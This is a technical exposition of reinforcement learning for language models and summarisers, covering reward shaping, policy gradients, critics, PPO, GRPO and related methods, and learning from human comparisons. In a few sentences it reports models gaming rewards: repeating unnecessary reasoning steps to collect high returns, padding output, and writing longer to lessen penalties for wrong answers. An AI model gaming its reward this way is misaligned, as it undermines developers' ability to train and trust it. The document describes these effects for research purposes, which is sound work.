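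Skipping the shaping reward on the last step does not help, though Grześ himself once suggested it. Suppose a developer scoring the bridge summaries rewards the improvement at each of the first two sentences and then gives the full final score. Summary A gets 5 + 1 + 7 = 13 and B gets 1 + 3 + 8 = 12, so the worse summary wins because the potential of the two-sentence prefix, 6 for A and 4 for B, never cancels. If the developer includes the last shaping reward and sets Φ = 0 at the end, the final step gives A 7 − 6 = 1 and B 8 − 4 = 4. The totals are then 7 and 8, and B is ahead again.

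Cancellation also requires the program to use the same value of Φ for the step that reaches a prefix and the step that leaves it, which is not guaranteed if Φ is a neural network that keeps learning. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives its potential from a prediction of how much text remains, warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that the guarantee holds even when the potential changes. These positions are compatible because the terms cancel, however often the network changes, if the program computes Φ once for each prefix and uses that value in both steps. If it recomputes Φ between the steps, the terms may not cancel. Keeping the network fixed while scoring any one output avoids the problem.

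### Paying for changes in practice

Machine translation offers a cleaner test of early reward than the experiment by Rioux and colleagues, because translation researchers have changed when the reward arrives without changing its total. The usual score, BLEU, measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, and a program can also compute it for a partial translation.

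Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, rewarded each word of a German–English translation with the change in BLEU that it produced, and set the potential of complete translations to zero. On held-out sentences, their system scored 23.16 BLEU with these rewards and 22.61 with a single reward at the end. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, made the same comparison on three larger tasks, with at least five runs for each setting:

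| Translation task | BLEU, reward at the end | BLEU, reward for each change |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.22 | 27.23 |
| English to Chinese | 34.46 | 34.47 |
| Chinese to English | 24.70 | 24.72 |

Neither study found any harm from early reward, but Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit either. Their learning rule explains why. It adjusts the probability of a word according to all the reward from that word onwards. When the rewards are changes in score, that sum is

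final score − score of the prefix before the word.

The subtracted score was already fixed when the policy chose the word, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. The only possible benefit is less noisy updates, and the nearly equal scores suggest that this mattered little here. Bahdanau and colleagues had more to gain because they trained a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow each possible next word. Their critic learned from the next reward plus its own later prediction. With a single reward at the end, it would have had to learn from its own predictions alone for most words.

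### A counterexample from summarisation

In summarisation itself, Henß, Mieskes and Gurevych (2015), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Adaptive Single- and Multi-Document Summarization*, rewarded each added sentence with the increase in the summary's ROUGE score:

r_t = score(summary after the step) − score(summary before it).

On DUC2004, Henß and colleagues' system reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.404, compared with 0.403 for the best configuration of Rioux and colleagues and 0.390 for Ryang and Abekawa. It did worse than Rioux and colleagues' system on ROUGE-2, which Henß and colleagues attribute to training on ROUGE-1. So a summariser with intermediate rewards can match one rewarded only at the end, and early reward does not always produce worse summaries.

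The tie is weak evidence about timing, though, because the systems differ in many other ways. Henß and colleagues calculated their rewards from human-written summaries in a separate training set, learned one policy for all clusters, and used a different algorithm and a larger set of features. Rioux and colleagues used no human summaries in training. Henß and colleagues published no run of their own system with the reward moved to the end, which would have isolated the effect of timing.

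Nor does the shaping theorem cover their system. They set the discount factor to 0.01, having found that higher values could lead to overfitting. The bridge summaries then earn

A: 5 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 5.01

B: 1 + 0.01 × 3 + 0.0001 × 4 ≈ 1.03.

Summary A wins easily because a policy with this discount factor picks the sentence that helps most immediately. The theorem would have required a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ equal to the discount factor, and a discounted final score as the original return. The short-sighted policy probably did well because ROUGE-1 counts single words. A sentence that covers important words usually keeps its value whatever follows, so choosing an opening for its later benefits gains little. This doesn't hold for coherence, and such a policy would never write summary B.

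### What withholding still buys

Premise 2 is not true in general, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Premise 1 is harder to dismiss. A prefix can be scored, as BLEU, ROUGE and the formula of Rioux and colleagues all do, but its score can be a poor guide to the finished output, as B's opening shows with its score of 1. The theorem guarantees that such a misleading score will not change which output is best, but not that the score will help anyone find that output.

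Wiewiora makes this precise in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for several algorithms that estimate the return for each action. With shaping rewards, such an algorithm makes the same updates as it would without them if Φ were added to its initial estimates. Shaping therefore speeds up learning if the potential is good and slows it down if the potential is bad. If Φ is the score of the prefix, the algorithm begins as though A's opening were worth 4 points more than B's, and it has to try endings like B's before it can correct that.

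The reward network learns from readers' comparisons of complete summaries, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. Withholding the reward until the summary is finished avoids using those scores. It also saves computation, as Rioux and colleagues noted. A forty-token summary needs one call to the scoring network instead of forty, a considerable saving when that network is a large language model.

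A reward given only at the end is also hard to get wrong. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, trained a controller that decides when a language-model agent should retrieve information, check its work, revise or submit. They proved a version of the shaping theorem for this setting and proved that a bonus for a particular action can change the best policy. For instance, if an unnecessary check lowers final quality by 1 point but earns a bonus of 2, the best policy under the new reward is to make the check. Although they had shown how to add intermediate reward safely, they trained on the final score alone.

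Their caution fits what others report about informal bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which episode ranks first. A language model cannot return to an earlier state, since every token makes the prefix longer, but it can pad its output. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that could collect very high returns by repeating unnecessary reasoning steps. Rewarding only the difference between neighbouring steps' scores capped those returns.

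### What withholding costs on long tasks

The drawback of withholding reward until the end grows with the length of the task. If a problem requires 24 intermediate results and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all of them right in about 0.5% of attempts. When only a correct final answer earns a reward, the other 99.5% of attempts all receive zero, including those that got only the last result wrong.

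In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on synthetic mathematics problems. They treated the intermediate results in each problem's reference solution as a list of points to reach. A second language model read four successively longer prefixes of each attempt and counted how many points the attempt had reached by the end of each prefix. The reward for each quarter of the attempt was the increase in that count. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on 400 million tokens. A problem's length is the number of links between the given facts and the answer.

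| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, one total for the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Increase in points for each quarter | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the short problems, rewarding only the final answer did slightly better than rewarding each quarter. At length 16, the final-answer reward barely improved on the untrained model. Most of the gain at that length came from giving partial credit rather than from giving reward earlier. A single total with partial credit raised the success rate from 8.4% to 33.4%, and splitting that total among the quarters added another 8 points. The split was decisive only at length 24. Rewarding segments for logical consistency did not help on the longer problems, presumably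 because an argument can be consistent without making progress toward the answer.

This reward differs slightly from the shaping of Ng and colleagues, because a failed attempt keeps the credit for the points it reached. On its own, that could let a failed attempt that reached many points earn more reward than a correct answer found by a shorter route. Fu and colleagues prevent this by counting every point as reached once the model gives the correct answer. They prove that the best policies are then the same as with a reward for the final answer alone, if some policy is certain to solve the problem.

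Without that certainty, the two rewards can rank approaches differently. Suppose a full solution earns ten points. One approach solves the problem half the time and otherwise earns nothing, while another always earns six points but never solves it. The first averages five points and the second six, so the second gets more partial credit even though it never succeeds. Fu and colleagues accept that when the token limit is too short for a full solution, the best behaviour under their reward is to make as much partial progress as possible.

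Partial credit helped on a set of hard problems that the starting model never solved within 4,000 tokens, where a reward for correct answers gave no training signal. Fu and colleagues trained the model with partial credit at that limit. When they then allowed it 16,000 tokens, it solved more problems than the best competing method. It also did better than a model they had trained with an 8,000-token limit, which had learned to guess an answer and stop early. Partial credit requires a reference solution to measure against, which readers don't supply when they choose between two finished summaries.

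## Training a policy from one final score

Suppose a policy writes summary B and the learned reward scores it 8. Training has to adjust the probabilities of the summary's three sentences using that one number. The oldest rule for doing this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It raises the log-probability of every sentence in proportion to the whole score, rather than dividing the score among them.

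### The policy gradient

The rule follows from a short calculation. The expected score for an input x is the sum, over all possible outputs y, of π(y | x) · R(x, y). A small change to the policy's parameters changes the probabilities but not the scores, so the gradient (the direction that raises the expected score fastest) is

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x),

because ∇π = π ∇log π. The right-hand side is an average over outputs that the policy writes itself, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The probability of an output is the product of its step probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

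∇J = average of R(x, y) · [∇log π(y₁ | x) + ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ].

Each term in the brackets is the direction that makes one step more likely, and each gets the same weight, R. Training doesn't require the gradient of the score, so any scoring function works.

If a good summary contains one poor sentence, this update makes the poor sentence more likely too. Correcting such mistakes depends on averaging across summaries, since those with the poor sentence will tend to score lower than those with a better sentence in its place.

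### Why unknown per-step rewards do not change the average

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, proved that this averaging works even if every step has a true reward of its own that nobody knows. Call these rewards r₁, …, r_T. A developer who knew them would weight step t only by the rewards from that step onwards, since a step cannot affect what came before it:

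weight of step t = r_t + … + r_T = R − (r₁ + … + r_(t−1)).

The sum in brackets depends only on the prefix, so call it c. Using R as the weight adds c to the weight of whichever step the policy takes next. On average, that contributes

c · Σ π(step) ∇log π(step) = c · Σ ∇π(step) = c · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible next steps always add up to 1. The two gradients therefore have the same average.

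In summary B, the three sentences improved the score by 1, 3 and 4. The third sentence has a weight of 4 if these improvements are used as per-step rewards, and 8 if the final score is used instead. The extra 4 comes from the first two sentences, so any third sentence written after them would also get it, and on average it doesn't push the policy toward any particular one.

The theorem requires the per-step rewards to add up to the final score (or, with a discount factor, their discounted sum to equal it). Suppose a developer cares about the accuracy of each sentence, but readers mostly judge style. The policy gradient will then improve the score that readers give, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy will improve.

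He and colleagues conclude that common training methods can already model token-level rewards, and that developers should focus on improving the score for the whole response. Their proof supports this only for averages. Training uses a limited number of outputs, so an estimate that is right on average can still be too noisy to use.

### How noise grows with length

A simple case shows the size of the problem. Let an output consist of T independent choices between 0 and 1, each with probability ½, and let its score S be the number of 1s. The policy has one parameter for each choice, the log-odds of choosing 1. For choice a_t, the gradient of the log-probability is then a_t − ½, which is +½ after a 1 and −½ after a 0. If the program subtracts the average score, T/2, from S, the update for choice t is

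(S − T/2)(a_t − ½) = ¼ + (a_t − ½) · [sum of (a_k − ½) over all the other choices].

The ¼ is the signal, and it correctly pushes towards choosing 1. The rest is noise from the other choices, a sum of T − 1 uncorrelated terms that are each +¼ or −¼, so its average is zero and its standard deviation is √(T−1)/4. Averaging over n outputs divides that standard deviation by √n, so it equals the signal when n = T − 1.

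With 40 choices, the noise in one output is about six times the signal, and it takes 39 outputs to make them equal. With 1,000 choices it takes 999. Even with that many outputs, the update for a given choice points the wrong way about 16% of the time. If the program received the reward for each choice and subtracted its average of ½, the update would be (a_t − ½)² = ¼ every time, and one output would be enough. Scoring outputs by the average of their choices instead of the sum doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

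These figures apply to this update rule, and another method might learn more from the same scores. But measurements on language models show a similar trend. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that, for 128 responses, the squared distance of the gradients from their mean grew in proportion to response length. *Think, then Score* (2026) analyses the same effect, starting from the fact that one number multiplies a sum of token gradients, which has more terms when the response is longer.

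### Baselines

The calculation that made c vanish also shows that the program can subtract any number that does not depend on the chosen step from the score without changing the average gradient. Such a number is called a baseline. The example used a baseline of T/2. Without it, the noise would have a standard deviation of √(T² + T − 1)/4, and with 40 choices, the program would need 1,639 outputs instead of 39.

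Subtracting the average score for each input also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in a learned reward.

The baseline can change from step to step. He and colleagues show, with a simplifying independence assumption, that a near-optimal baseline is the value of the prefix, which is the final score expected from there. For choice t in the example, this removes the noise from earlier choices, because their results are already known. The T − t later choices still add noise, so the first choice still needs T − 1 outputs and the last needs only one. Even a perfect baseline only halves the noise variance on average here, because it cannot predict choices that the policy has yet to make.

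### Critics and temporal-difference learning

The true value of a prefix is unknown, so a critic has to learn to estimate it. The direct method is to sample many complete outputs from the policy and train the critic to predict each output's final score from every one of its prefixes. All prefixes of one output have the same target, but the critic can still learn different values for them because similar prefixes in other outputs lead to different scores.

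Temporal-difference learning uses the critic's own prediction for the next prefix as the target. Gao and colleagues used a neural version in their interactive summariser. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a finished summary from a stored collection of 5,000, favouring those the critic currently values highly.
2. It splits the summary into drafts, consisting of the first sentence, the first two sentences, and so on.
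3. The target for the last draft is its learned rank, meaning the number of summaries that the learned reward places below it.
4. The target for each earlier draft is the critic's value for the next draft.
5. The program adjusts the critic to reduce the squared differences between its values and these targets.

A second copy of the critic, updated only every 50 rounds, supplies the values in the fourth step so that the targets don't shift with every adjustment to the critic. The trained critic directly determines the policy, because the probability of adding a sentence is proportional to e raised to the value of the resulting draft.

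The learned rank affects the values of earlier drafts only gradually. In a four-sentence summary, it affects the value of the last draft immediately, but it reaches the value of the opening sentence only after three updates of the copy, which take 150 of the 3,000 training rounds. A text of a thousand tokens would need 999 updates. In practice a network can be faster, because training it on one draft also changes its values for similar drafts.

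Gao and colleagues compared this critic with two linear ones, using a reward based on ROUGE and human reference summaries. On DUC2004, with summaries of up to 100 words, the neural critic reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.492, compared with 0.473 for ordinary linear temporal-difference learning and 0.457 for a least-squares variant. The advantage shrank when the reward came from comparisons by a simulated user. After ten comparisons, the neural critic scored 0.388 and the ordinary linear one 0.384, a difference that was not significant. After 100 comparisons, they scored 0.407 and 0.391. Gao and colleagues attributed the smaller advantage to noise in the reward, since a more accurate critic helps little when the score it predicts is poor.

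Besides using a critic as a baseline, the program can weight each choice by the change in the critic's value after that choice. In the binary example, a perfect critic's value rises by ½ after each 1 and falls by ½ after each 0. With these changes as weights, the update is ¼ with no noise, even though the reward still comes only at the end. But errors in the critic's values bias the update, and collecting more outputs does not average that bias away.

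### Generalised advantage estimation

Most systems mix the critic's predictions with the actual final score. The temporal-difference error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(next prefix) − V(current prefix),

where V is the critic's value, and is zero once the output is finished. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

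The result estimates the step's advantage, or how much better the step was than the policy's average choice at that point. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, only the immediate change in value counts. With γ = λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving A_t = R − V(current prefix). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write out this case for language models in *TPPO*. A smaller λ reduces noise but makes the estimate depend more on the critic.

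When the only reward comes at the end, it enters the sum through the last error, whose weight is (γλ) raised to the number of steps remaining:

| γλ | 10 steps before the end | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ at 1, λ alone controls the trade-off, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.95 as a common default for λ. At 0.95, the final score has practically no direct effect on a token a thousand steps earlier. The policy can still learn about that token from the critic if the critic's value changes right after it. But developers often train the critic with the same λ, so the final score barely affects the critic's early predictions either.

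In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe such a failure. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.95 for both the policy and the critic, the model's responses became much shorter and it solved only 5.6% of problems in a test drawn from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

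Besides the fading reward, they blamed the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to score early prefixes low because they are incomplete. The critic then undervalued early prefixes, which made early tokens look better than they were. According to them, this taught the policy to write shorter responses.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, then kept λ at 1 for the critic throughout. The policy could use a different λ:

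| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

The critic needed the full final score, but the policy learned better when its updates relied partly on the critic. The drop at λ = 1 is consistent with the noise argument, because the critic then serves only as a baseline.

### From a score to token rewards

In training from human feedback, the reward for each token usually has two parts. The last token receives the score for the whole response, and every token, including the last, pays a KL penalty for moving away from the model that training started from (the reference model):

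r_t = −β log [π(y_t | prefix) / π_ref(y_t | prefix)], plus R(x, y) if y_t is the last token.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting towards strange text that the learned reward overrates. The penalty gives every token a reward, but this reward doesn't show which tokens made the response good.

He et al. note that developers can apply the penalty to each token or once to the whole response. The token penalties add up to the whole-response penalty, so the average gradient is the same. Applying the penalty per token can reduce noise, because each token's update then includes only the penalties for that token and later ones.

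The total penalty tends to grow with the length of the output. If β is 0.05 and the logarithm of the probability ratio averages 0.1 per token, a forty-token summary loses 0.2 points and a thousand-token answer loses 5. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could stop a model from learning to reason at length, and reports longer, more detailed reasoning after adding a reward for length. Yuan and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that a model cannot exploit a rule-based check of the answer the way it can exploit a learned reward.

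Some outputs reach the length limit before the policy produces an end token. The developer must then choose whether to treat the episode as ended. If it is treated as ended, the value after the last token is zero, and the developer can give the unfinished text a penalty or a low score. Otherwise, the program can use the critic's estimate of the score the text would have reached. The code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* marks the last token as the end of an episode if it is an end token, or if the program cut the response off and penalised it for being unfinished.

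Gao and colleagues' summariser also treats any draft over the length limit as final. A penalty for cut-off outputs teaches the policy to finish in time, but it lowers the reward for good reasoning that needed more space.

### PPO and methods with one weight for every token

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the standard method that uses a critic. It updates the policy several times from the same batch of outputs, so it needs fewer new ones. To limit how far the policy changes, it tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the output was generated. When the advantage is positive, raising the ratio above 1 + ε does not improve the objective any further, and the same is true of lowering it below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. A typical ε is 0.2. The critic gives each token its own advantage, but it is usually about as large as the policy itself,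 according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so training needs far more memory.

Three popular alternatives don't use a critic. They score whole outputs, subtract a baseline for the input, and give every token in an output the same weight.

- **RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several outputs for an input, and each output's baseline is the average score of the others. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to training language models from human feedback.
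- **ReMax** uses the score of one extra output, written by always choosing the most probable next token. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the formula.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average score of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's limit on the ratio.

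Suppose four summaries score 8, 7, 6 and 3, and the summary made of the most probable tokens scores 7. Every token then gets the following weight:

| Score of the summary | RLOO | ReMax | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | −1.60 |

RLOO's baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because it is computed from the other outputs, which are independent of the one it applies to. In the binary example with groups of eight, using this baseline requires only about 14% more outputs than using the exact average score as the baseline.

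By dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores, GRPO discards information from the comparisons about the absolute size of the gaps between outputs. Scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3 get the same weights as scores of 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.03, although the Bradley–Terry model would predict clear preferences among the first four and nearly even splits among the second four. If all outputs in a group have the same score, every weight is zero.

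Another side effect comes from the way GRPO averages over tokens. In the version described in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO divides each response's total by its length, so a token's weight is 0.01 in a 100-token response and 0.001 in a 1,000-token response. This offsets the extra noise of long responses, but *ARLArena* (2026) points out that it also rewards short correct responses more strongly and punishes long wrong ones less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar effect for PPO with λ below 1, where the part of the average loss that comes from the final reward shrinks in proportion to length. A model can therefore reduce its punishment for a wrong answer by writing more.

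He et al. expected PPO to outperform the critic-free methods, provided its critic starts from good values, because its baseline changes with the prefix. Their experiments support this condition. On the AIME test, PPO with the corrected critic solved 41.9% of the problems, GRPO 35.8% and ordinary PPO 5.6%. Wang et al. compared the methods on two smaller models, with eight responses per training problem. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in per cent, on seven mathematics tests.

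| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

The ordinary critic did no better than giving every token the same weight. To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated the true values of prefixes by sampling many continuations, then checked whether the critic correctly predicted if the value rose or fell from one prefix to the next. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose slightly.

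Their own method, TPPO, keeps PPO but changes the critic. When an answer is either right or wrong, the value of a prefix is its probability of success. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in successful continuations divided by its probability in failed ones. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the chance rises to 75%. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the TPPO critic, trained only on final outcomes, outputs one number per token and keeps a running total.

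Better tracking of individual changes may not be the main reason for the large gains of seven and eight points over PPO. In a test with a fixed policy, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. The advantages improved more. During training, their signs agreed with the sampled estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. With λ = 1, an advantage is the final score minus the value of the prefix, so it can be accurate when that value is about right, even if the critic misses which token changed it.

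Giving every token the same weight becomes less reasonable as outputs get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls it a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. Solutions to school mathematics problems are about 500 tokens long, while one model averaged about 23,000 tokens on AIME problems. In one software-engineering set-up, agents used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. If a wrong action on the third turn makes such an attempt fail, all the correct actions after it get the same penalty as the wrong one.

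### When most outputs score zero

In the binary example, every output had an informative score, and the difficulty was noise. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested a harsher terminal reward. A small network had to transform a string of 7 to 10 binary symbols according to a rule, and it received a reward only if every symbol was correct. A random attempt succeeds on average once in 128 tries at length 7 and once in 1,024 at length 10.

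Kaddour's method, TPO, samples a group of outputs as GRPO does, but uses their scores to set target probabilities. It multiplies each output's current share of the group's probability by e^u, where u is the output's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. For two equally likely outputs with u = 1 and u = −1, the targets are 88% and 12%. TPO trains the policy to match these targets and stops changing it once they match, whereas a policy-gradient update has no such stopping point.

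The table gives the percentage of strings with at least one mistake after training. TPO and GRPO made eight attempts at each of 100 inputs per update. PPO made one attempt per input, first with 100 inputs and then with 800 to match the total number of attempts TPO and GRPO made.

| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
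| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO, 100 attempts per update | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |
| PPO, 800 attempts per update | 38.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | over 95 |

Giving PPO eight times as many attempts helped only at length 9 and made the results much worse at lengths 7 and 8. If noise in the gradient were the main obstacle, the extra attempts should have helped at every length. Kaddour concludes that the bottleneck was getting useful signal out of rare successes, not the variance of the gradient. The runs with 800 attempts also used a higher learning rate, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the extra attempts. TPO's error at length 10 was 7.4% in one set of runs and 19.0% in a second set, apparently with the same TPO settings, so single entries in the table are uncertain.

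Kaddour tested this more directly with an ablation that kept TPO's outputs and standardised scores but replaced the matching step with an ordinary policy-gradient update. The error at length 10 rose above 99%. Both versions had the same kind of information from each group, so the difference came from the update.

At the start of training on strings of length 8, about 90% of groups contained no success, even with 32 attempts per group. The attempts in such a group all score the same, so no baseline can help. Yet when Kaddour excluded groups whose scores were all equal, GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%, probably because the KL penalty on these groups had pulled the policy back after large updates from the few successes. That would also explain why GRPO did so badly without the penalty.

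GRPO's weakness was partly due to its settings. With 32 attempts per group, its error fell from 37.6% with two passes through each batch to 1.1% with 16 passes. TPO's error stayed below 2.3% at every setting tried, so its advantage there was mostly that it needed less tuning.

The method also worked on language models, though only on small ones of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended with about 85–87% correct. On graph-colouring puzzles, GRPO's score stayed near zero for 300 updates with one of the models, while TPO reached about 0.96. With the other model, GRPO reached about 0.81 and TPO about 0.96.

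## What a learned reward adds to using comparisons directly

PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms need a score for each of the many outputs the policy tries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained each policy on two million outputs, but collected only 5,000 human comparisons for their simplest tasks. On those tasks, the learned reward supplied about 400 scores for each human comparison.

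A program could use each comparison to adjust the policy directly, without learning a reward. This removes a stage of training and any errors the learned reward would introduce. The case for learning a reward therefore depends on how much human effort it saves or how much it improves the outputs.

### Using each comparison once

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, studied the direct method on translation. Their system gives each output y a score U(y), a weighted sum of features such as the phrases it contains. In each round it picks an ordered pair of outputs with probability proportional to

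e^(U(first) − U(second)).

The first output is therefore usually one that the system rates highly, and the second one that it rates poorly. A judge then says which is better. If the judge agrees with the system's order, the weights stay as they are. If the judge prefers the second output, the system changes its weights w by

w ← w − η · [features of first − features of second − the average such difference],

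where η is a small step size and the average runs over the pairs the system might have shown. For example, if the system shows summary A ahead of summary B and the reader prefers B, the features that A has and B lacks tend to lose weight. The system then discards the comparison and picks a new pair.

In the experiment, a French–English translation system trained on parliamentary debates was adapted to news commentary. A program simulated the judge by comparing each translation with a human one. After 115,000 comparisons, the system's BLEU score had risen from 26.5 to 27.3, while a system trained on news translations scored 28.3. A version that received a numerical score for one translation at a time reached only 26.7 and needed 370,000 rounds. Sokolov and colleagues suggest that comparisons worked faster because they produced less noisy updates. On a second task, marking the noun phrases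 in a sentence, the system started from scratch and needed 4.7 million comparisons.

A translation service with many users may be able to collect that many comparisons, but one person who wants a summary of one set of documents can't. Readers in a later study took 43 seconds on average to compare two short summaries. At that speed, 115,000 comparisons would take about 1,400 hours.

### Asking first, training afterwards

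Gao and colleagues call the direct approach structured prediction from partial information (SPPI) and attribute its need for many comparisons to two weaknesses. The first is that it rarely compares good summaries with each other. If three summaries have scores of 8, 7 and 3, the formula above makes the system show the 8 ahead of the 3 about 55 times as often as the 8 ahead of the 7. The system soon learns to tell good summaries from bad ones, but it gets little information about which of the good ones is best. The second weakness is that each comparison leads to at most one small update.

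The APRIL system first asks the reader to compare some pairs of summaries and fits a Bradley–Terry score to all the answers. It then trains a policy on that score for thousands of episodes, without further comparisons from the reader.

The terminal reward is the summary's rank among all the candidates, estimated from the fitted scores. Using the rank discards the size of the gaps between scores, but that doesn't change which policy is best here. Adding a sentence to a draft always has the same result, so the best policy writes the top-ranked summary every time.

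Ten answers are far too few to fit the score from scratch, since it has 200 weights. APRIL therefore mixes it with a hand-written formula h, the one that Ryang and Abekawa used as their reward:

score(y) = (1 − α) · h(y) + α · (learned score of y).

Gao and colleagues set α to 0.3 after ten comparisons and to 0.7 after a hundred. When they dropped the formula by setting α to 1, ten comparisons never produced a better ranking than the formula alone, no matter how the program chose the pairs.

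The choice of pairs mattered more as the number of questions grew. Gao and colleagues measured the correlation between the fitted ranking and a simulated judge's true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The hand-written formula alone scored 0.30. After 100 answers from a judge that never erred, the correlation was 0.38 with random pairs, 0.49 with SPPI's rule and 0.59 with an uncertainty rule, which picks the summaries whose ranking is least certain. With the least reliable judge, SPPI's rule and the uncertainty rule tied at 0.33. That judge made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar quality, which SPPI's rule mostly avoids.

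The extended version of APRIL also reduces how much the user has to read. Gao and colleagues keep one summary from the previous question and pair it with a new one that differs from it as much as possible, so ten comparisons involve reading 11 summaries instead of the 20 that SPPI requires.

### Ten comparisons against a hundred

The first version of APRIL was tested against SPPI with five simulated judges. The judges compared summaries using a true quality score that combined three ROUGE measures and had a maximum of about 3. One judge always chose the better summary, one chose at random 10% of the time, and one chose at random 30% of the time. The other two followed a logistic curve, so they made more errors when the scores were close. With a quality gap of 1, the more reliable of these two chose correctly 97% of the time and the other 73%. The table gives the ROUGE-1 of the resulting summaries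 on DUC2004. Without any comparisons, both systems scored 0.372.

| Simulated judge | SPPI, 10 comparisons | SPPI, 100 comparisons | APRIL, 10 comparisons | APRIL, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.378 | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.415 |
| Random in 10% of cases | 0.372 | 0.390 | 0.403 | 0.411 |
| Random in 30% of cases | 0.370 | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| Logistic, less noise | 0.375 | 0.387 | 0.398 | 0.407 |
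| Logistic, more noise | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.391 |

On this dataset, APRIL did better with ten comparisons than SPPI with a hundred, whichever judge answered. On DUC2002, APRIL still did better with the two logistic judges, but the two systems performed almost equally with the other three.

The experiment does not show how much of the advantage comes from fitting a score, because APRIL also chose its pairs differently, relied on a hand-written formula and used another learning algorithm, and Gao and colleagues did not test these changes separately. A separate test in the extended study isolates the benefit of reuse better. Gao and colleagues fitted a reward to 300 comparisons, froze it, and trained policies on it for different numbers of episodes. The summaries kept improving with more training and no new comparisons, whereas SPPI would have had to stop after 300 updates.

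### What readers can manage

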